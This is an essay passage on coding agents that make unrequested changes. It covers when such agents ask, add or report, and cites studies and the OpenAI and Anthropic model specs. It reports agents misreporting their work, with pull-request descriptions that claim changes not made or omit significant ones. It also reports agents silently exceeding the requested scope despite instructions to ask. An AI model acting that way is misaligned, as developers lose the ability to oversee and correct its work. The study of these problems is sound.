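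The nine runs show that an agent can make this kind of decision without asking, even when the prompt has told it to ask if it can't justify a choice. They also show that passing tests won't reveal the decision. Nine runs are far too few to estimate a rate. Even if they were a fair sample, asking in five of nine runs would be compatible with a true asking rate between about 21% and 86%. Twelve successes out of 12 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about a quarter. Every run also used the same invented program, so the results may not carry over to other projects.

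The runs also do not show how the agents rank, because the model, harness and prompt all differed between them. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 asked in all three of its runs, and two Codex set-ups each asked in one of three.

The author also counted only asking as correct. An agent that picked one queue and clearly said so would have failed, although some developers would prefer that to being asked about a few lines of code.

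### Whether agents disclose their extra changes

Acting first and reporting afterward works only if the agent includes the extra work in its report. Agents can identify some of their surplus code when asked to audit a patch, so they could presumably list it without being asked. There is little evidence on how often they do.

In the largest study, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found that 406 (1.7%) had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. The score depends on whether the description is long enough for the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. The score detected only 55% of the clear mismatches that human readers found in a sample of 600.

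A score like this can catch a description that mentions new tests when no test file has changed. It would probably miss a description that reads "Adds a CSV export" when the patch also contains an audit log. The 1.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how many pull requests contain undisclosed extras.

The researchers also read and classified 432 descriptions that were at least partly inaccurate. The agent had claimed changes it hadn't made in 45.4% of these, and had left out significant changes in 22.0%. In refactoring pull requests, omissions were the most common fault, at 40.5%. This is a problem because a refactor can touch many parts of a program that the developer wasn't thinking about.

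Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions badly mismatched the code, compared with 80.0% of the rest. This gap may partly reflect unfinished work rather than poor reporting. More than half of the mismatched pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, which most often described work it hadn't done. Maintainers accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's mismatched pull requests, and they would have had good reason to reject unfinished work however it was described. Cursor most often left changes out of its descriptions. Maintainers accepted 67.7% of its mismatched pull requests and 73.3% of its others, a difference that could be chance because only 31 were mismatched. They may not have noticed the omissions, or may not have minded them.

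*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions matched their diffs slightly better than human descriptions did on two automatic measures of similarity in meaning (0.94 against 0.93, and 0.83 against 0.78). This is only weak evidence of full disclosure, because a description can be about the right subject and still omit something. In the session logs, agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up a growing share of the problems.

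A better study, which nobody seems to have published, would list every unrequested change in a patch and check whether the agent's summary mentions it.

### Whether developers read the reports, and what interruptions cost

How well disclosure works also depends on what the reader checks. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 agent users, 56% said they inspect diffs when reviewing an agent's code, and 63% said they compare the result with the requirements. More than half find large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 69% agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. These figures don't cover the agent's closing summary, but a busy developer may well read a short summary instead of the diff, which would make an omission from it matter more.

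Asking for approval doesn't guarantee that the developer pays attention. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may be reasonable, but Wu and colleagues found that 64% of respondents often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% even among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. If an agent asks about every variable name, the developer may also approve the audit log without looking closely.

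Of the developers surveyed, 65% wanted the agent to consult them before changing critical code, live systems or anything that affects security, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were unclear. Those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested were more likely to want a check-in when it departed from the plan (59% against 34%).

Direct measurements of how much a question burdens a developer are hard to find. Wu and colleagues asked people how mentally demanding they found ten kinds of supervision, including monitoring agents while doing other work. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of the ten as very or extremely demanding. Answering questions is only one part of supervision, and the survey can't separate the burden a question adds from the work a good one could save, such as finding a wrong guess in the diff.

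### Gathering decisions before coding

A planning mode is meant to reduce interruptions by settling the main decisions before the agent edits any code. Usually, the agent writes a plan and the developer approves or changes it. The plan may contain dozens of decisions in a few pages of prose, and the developer can approve them all with one click. Jochen Lillich approved the oversized Greenhouse proposal in much the same way, without understanding it.

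In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) tried asking the developer about each decision separately. Their tool, Aporia, reads the code and shows the developer yes-or-no questions, five at a time, with an argument for each answer. One example is "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" Aporia saves the answers in a list that the developer can edit, and writes tests for each one. The agent changes the program only when the developer is satisfied.

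Fourteen programmers each used Aporia and Claude Code's planning workflow, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had 25 minutes per task to add features to a website for managing academic conferences. One task was to decide who could see which details of a submitted paper, much like deciding who may export the customer list.

With Aporia, participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to questions, and about three times as many decisions in total. Nine of the 14 said it raised points they hadn't thought of. After each task, participants described from memory how their program behaved, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described were wrong with Aporia, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the paper because it didn't check access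 to the PDF.

Participants rated the two tools about equally for mental demand, effort and frustration, even though one asked many more questions. This is encouraging, but a study of 14 people could miss a moderate difference. Participants also gave the task their full attention, whereas a developer who has left an agent to work alone must interrupt other work to answer.

Four participants found some of the questions irrelevant, and one called some "too detailed" and others "too obvious". In early trials, people felt overwhelmed by too many questions at once and found it tiring to write out every answer, so the final version uses small batches and yes-or-no answers.

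Some silent decisions remained. On average, participants didn't mention 1.7 of the rules in their finished code with Aporia and 2.6 with Claude Code, a difference that could be due to chance. In one program, for example, the list of possible reviewers was in alphabetical order, but the participant hadn't described any order. Questions asked before coding also can't cover problems the agent discovers only once it starts work. Kasibatla and colleagues therefore recommend combining early questions with a way to revisit decisions during development.

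## When supplying an unrequested standard is justified

An agent that makes an unrequested addition to the CSV export is deciding something on the developer's behalf, whether it adds a permission check, which probably helps the developer, or an exporter interface, which probably makes work for them. Philosophers have long argued about when one person may decide for another, and their distinctions settle some of these cases. In the rest, the agent has to weigh the likely value of an addition against the trouble an unwanted one would cause and the interruption of asking first.

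### Whether an agent's additions are paternalistic

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes it will be good for them.

An unrequested class interferes very little if the developer knows about it and can delete it in a minute. It interferes more if the agent doesn't mention it, because the developer then has no chance to decide whether to keep it. Consent depends on how the developer delegated the work. A developer who writes "structure this however you like" has agreed to some surprises in advance. If the instructions were "no new classes", the developer has already refused the class.

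Most over-engineering probably fails the condition about belief. Philosophers dispute whether language models believe anything, but a developer can test whether an agent's additions depend on the developer's interests. Suppose the developer explains that a script will run only once. If the agent still adds retries and a settings file, habit explains the additions better than concern for the developer does. Luo and colleagues found many such cases in session logs.

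In *Aligned to whom?*, Lopopolo (2026), a software engineer, suggests that coding agents handle exceptions too defensively because non-experts rewarded this during training. He gives no evidence about how any particular model was trained, and researchers have produced over-editing in small models with automatic tests as the only reward. Whether the reward came from people or tests, the agent adds the `try` block because training reinforced similar code, not because of anything about the person who wanted a CSV file.

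The people who write an agent's instructions can act paternalistically through it because they have beliefs and reasons. Anthropic chose a standard for its users when it told Claude Code to consider security even if they hadn't asked. Protecting them was presumably only part of the reason, since insecure code often harms other people.

The permission check is a clear example because it mainly protects customers. John Stuart Mill, the best-known opponent of paternalism, accepted that society may restrain people to prevent harm to others, so even a strict follower of Mill could defend the check.

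### Ignorance, refusal and defaults

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism allows interfering with people who endanger themselves only if their choice is not really voluntary, for instance because they don't know an important fact. Hard paternalism, which Feinberg rejected, overrides even informed, voluntary choices. In the usual example, which comes from Mill, a man is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. A bystander may hold him back long enough to warn him, but on Feinberg's view must let him go if he understands the danger and still wants to cross.

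A developer who has never thought about audit logs is like the man at the bridge. Feinberg's principle supports telling the developer that the export keeps no record of downloads, and perhaps waiting for an answer. It doesn't support building the log, because a warning removes the ignorance with much less work. If the developer replies "no log, this is a prototype", adding one for the developer's own good would be hard paternalism.

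A warning helps only if the developer understands it. Jochen Lillich approved the Greenhouse proposal, for instance, but his approval was hardly better informed than silence would have been. An agent should therefore describe the consequence of a choice ("if somebody leaks the list, you won't know who downloaded it") before naming a technique.

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein point out that an employer has to either enrol new staff in a pension plan automatically or wait for them to sign up, and that many people stay with whichever arrangement they find. Since neither option is neutral, Thaler and Sunstein recommend the default that leaves people better off by their own judgement, provided they can easily opt out. A coding agent that builds an export feature also has to either include a permission check or leave it out, so it chooses a default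 even when it builds only what the developer typed.

Developers can opt out of the permission check by deleting one line. The exporter interface will be harder to remove once other code and tests depend on it. Developers can't opt out of an audit log they don't know about, so a silent addition fails Thaler and Sunstein's condition even when the code is easy to delete.

### Why agents should have standards

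The best argument for unrequested standards is that novices can't request protections they have never heard of. One sentence about security made GPT-5.6 Sol's code much safer, but the user has to know to include it. If agents add protection only on request, beginners will get less safe software than experts.

However, beginners are also the people least able to tell a good standard from a bad one. Lopopolo says his expertise lets him see the faults in a model's software, so he hesitates to trust the same model with accounting or law, where he couldn't see them. A beginner who asks for a CSV export can't tell whether 200 lines of resilience code are prudent or pointless, and will need the agent's help with every later change. A beginner's ignorance therefore best justifies small protections against serious harm, and gives an agent little reason to choose an elaborate design.

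Another argument comes from professional duty. The code of ethics that the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society adopted for software engineers in 1999 asks them to serve clients and employers in ways consistent with the public interest. An engineer who builds the export for a client should protect the client's customers, even if the request doesn't mention it. If an agent now does the engineer's work, it should give those customers the same protection.

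But engineers, unlike agents, can lose their jobs or reputations over a leak, usually know the client, and can find out what the law requires. Professional duty also has limits. An architect's duty includes widening a staircase to meet the fire rules, but not spending the client's money on a wider one out of personal taste. Similarly, professional duty supports adding the permission check, but not the exporter interface or forty new variable names.

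### Why agents should defer

Developers often know things that the agent can't find in the code. They may know that the prototype will be discarded by Friday, that a regulator has asked for download records, or that a colleague is already rewriting the customer page.

A defender of standards can reply that the agent sometimes knows more about the code than the developer does. It may have read the permission rule an hour ago, when the developer hasn't looked at it in two years. The developer's extra knowledge also doesn't help if the agent never obtains it, and agents rarely ask about constraints a request leaves out. Deference should therefore include checking the project's conventions for the developer's preferences, and asking if necessary.

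Developers also have to maintain the code after the agent's session ends. Somebody will have to read the exporter interface, update it and explain it to new colleagues. It seems fair that the people who will do this work should decide whether to take it on.

The same reasoning counts against deferring to the user on the permission check, because leaving it out would mostly harm the customers. It also limits the user's authority when a team will maintain the export for years. The team's agreed conventions should then usually count for more than one member's taste, and certainly for more than the agent's.

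Scale is a further reason for deference. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality at a very broad level. The same concern applies to engineering taste, to a lesser degree. A popular model that adds too many interfaces affects a large share of the world's new code, while a programmer with the same habit affects only a team. But omissions spread just as widely, so a model that leaves out permission checks unless somebody asks will leave them out of thousands of applications.

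### A rule for adding, asking or leaving out

These arguments turn on how likely the developer is to want the addition and how much a mistake would cost. Let `p` be the chance that the developer would want it, `B` its benefit if wanted, `C` its cost if unwanted, and `a` the cost of asking. The expected values are:

```
add silently:  pB − (1 − p)C
ask first:     pB − a
leave out:     0
```

Asking keeps the benefit of an addition the developer wants and prevents the harm of an unwanted one, but `a` applies in both cases. The formula assumes that the developer answers correctly.

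The numbers below are illustrative, with `a` set to 1, so a benefit of 100 means the addition is worth as much to the developer as avoiding 100 questions.

| Addition | p | B | C | Add silently | Ask first | Leave out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 94.9 | 94.0 | 0 | Add |
| Audit log | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | Ask |
| General exporter interface | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | −8.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Leave out |

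Asking is better than adding the standard if `(1 − p)C` is greater than `a`, and better than leaving it out if `pB` is greater than `a`. An agent should therefore ask only if the expected loss from each possible mistake is greater than the loss from asking. For the permission check, the expected loss from an unwanted addition is 0.05 × 2, or 0.1, which is too small to justify an interruption. For the exporter interface, the expected benefit is only 0.5, so asking isn't justified either.

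The right choice depends on the project. If the developer has already mentioned that Excel files come next, `p` for the exporter interface might rise to 0.95. Adding the interface would then be worth 4.25 and asking would be worth 3.75, so the agent should add it.

### What a report adds

An agent can also make the choice itself and tell the developer. For the audit log, suppose the developer loses 0.2 by reading the agent's note. If the agent added the log, a developer who doesn't want it can remove it, losing 2 instead of the full 10. If the agent left it out, a developer who wants it can request it, and the slightly late log is worth 9 instead of 10.

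| Policy for the audit log | Developer always reads the note | Developer reads half the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Leave it out and report | 4.3 | 2.15 |
| Add it and report | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Add it silently | 0 | 0 |

Leaving the log out and reporting the omission is slightly better than asking, because the work doesn't stop, but only if the developer reads more than about 93% of such notes. For a choice this uncertain, an agent should ask if it suspects that nobody will read its summary, assuming somebody will see the question.

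Developers need to know how their program behaves even if they agree with every choice in it, and participants in the Aporia study sometimes didn't know. The model omits this need, so it implies that reporting the permission check is hardly worth the reading time, since the developer almost certainly wants the check. A line such as "only people who can view the customer page can download the file" takes little time to read and lets the developer catch a wrong rule.

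### Where the rule fails

The agent has to estimate `p`, and its estimate may be wrong for the same reason that it over-engineers. If a model learned in training that good exports have interfaces, it may estimate `p` at 0.95 when the true value is 0.1. It will then follow the rule and add the interface for an expected gain of 4.25, when the true expected result is a loss of 8.5. The rule can't correct this bias, so the agent needs evidence from outside its own habits, such as how the project's other exports work.

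Some decisions need only a rough estimate of `p`. With the values in the table, the agent should add the permission check at any `p` above 0.5 and ask about the audit log at any `p` between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent that can't tell whether half or three quarters of developers would want the log should therefore ask, since both estimates fall within that range.

The rule also fails to account for harm to others, because `p` and `B` describe only what the developer wants. If a careless developer has only a 0.5% chance of wanting the permission check, then under the rule, the agent should leave it out, although the customers need it as much as before. Adding the customers' benefit to the total would create another problem, because the agent could then add the check even when the developer has explicitly refused it. If that benefit is 100, adding the refused check is worth 100 − 2, or 98.

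Secretly adding a check that the developer has rejected would be a mistake even if the customers' interests matter more than the developer's. The developer may have a good reason for rejecting it, perhaps that the "customers" are firms in a public directory, and can't correct an agent that disobeys in secret. A better policy is to add the check if the developer has said nothing, and to object or refuse openly if the developer has rejected it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, takes a similar view of refusals. It says Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector", which may keep its reasons to itself but must make clear that it isn't helping.

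The rule also treats each question separately, although every question makes the next one less likely to get proper attention. Take a minor choice where `p` is 0.5 and `B` and `C` are both 3. Asking is worth 0.5, so under the rule an agent facing 40 such choices would ask 40 questions, for a total gain of 20. If the developer starts approving everything after the tenth, the other 30 answers carry no information. Each of those questions then loses 1, and the total becomes a loss of 25.

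OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, warned that frequently asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything automatically. An agent can avoid this by using the project's conventions to settle small choices and asking only about the few that matter, preferably all at once.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement where instructions don't address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude generally favours judgement over fixed rules, except where mistakes would be severe or judgement might be unreliable.

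Both companies want their models to act on more than the literal request. Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to respect standards that users might not think to mention. For example, a user probably wants Claude to keep using the same programming language. Handling commas in the CSV file is a similar standard. But Askell and colleagues also caution Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask if a request is genuinely ambiguous.

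OpenAI puts more emphasis on the danger of guessing what users want. In passages of its new Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases the user did not anticipate, but one that privately decides what the user "really" wants risks paternalism. The model may raise consequences the user overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

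This fits the audit log, since an agent can mention the missing record and leave the choice to the developer. It is harder to apply to the permission check. A strict reading of the passage might require the agent to ask before adding the check, because it is only predicting that 95% of developers would want it. That reading would be unworkable, because the agent also relies on a prediction when it handles commas. OpenAI's other values also support the check. They include minimising harm and "care", which covers following professional norms and doing work people can rely on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The audit log is one such case for a coding agent.

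Anthropic's main example on scope is a user who asks Claude to fix one bug. If Claude notices others, it should point them out but "not necessarily" fix them. This wording allows some unrequested repairs, but Anthropic's later instruction for Fable 5.1 rules out most of them. OpenAI's 2025 Spec was stricter. It required the model to keep to the agreed scope even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's best interest, and to seek approval if a wider scope would substantially improve the result.

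The ban is less helpful for deciding whether an exporter interface falls within "add a button". The side effects OpenAI listed in that version were mainly things like purchases, emails and deleted files, and its coding example was a simple memory leak that the agent fixed and described in a sentence. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar in philosophy and practice, so the general approach probably remains. Users can now explicitly override the rule on limiting side effects, so a developer clearly has the authority to write "tidy up whatever you find".

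If an agent disagrees with an instruction, both companies want it to say so and then usually comply. Askell and colleagues say that Claude can voice concerns about how a user wants a bug fixed but should still try to fix it that way. In 2025 OpenAI compared the model to a conscientious employee who pushes back politely and respects the user's final decision. An agent that dislikes the plain export function can therefore recommend an interface once, then write the plain function.

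Neither company extends this deference to every choice that affects other people. Askell and colleagues limit the user's right to decide to matters within the user's "own life and purview", and customers' personal details fall only partly within that limit. They also want Claude to consider the wellbeing of people it isn't working for. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new Spec puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information when it explains the purpose of its highest-level rules, which users cannot override. Either company's models might therefore refuse if a developer insists on leaving a private customer list open to anyone.

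Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models don't always behave that way. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given bugs that somebody had already fixed, it often fixed some other problem instead. Under the constitution, it should usually have mentioned that problem and let the developer decide what to do.
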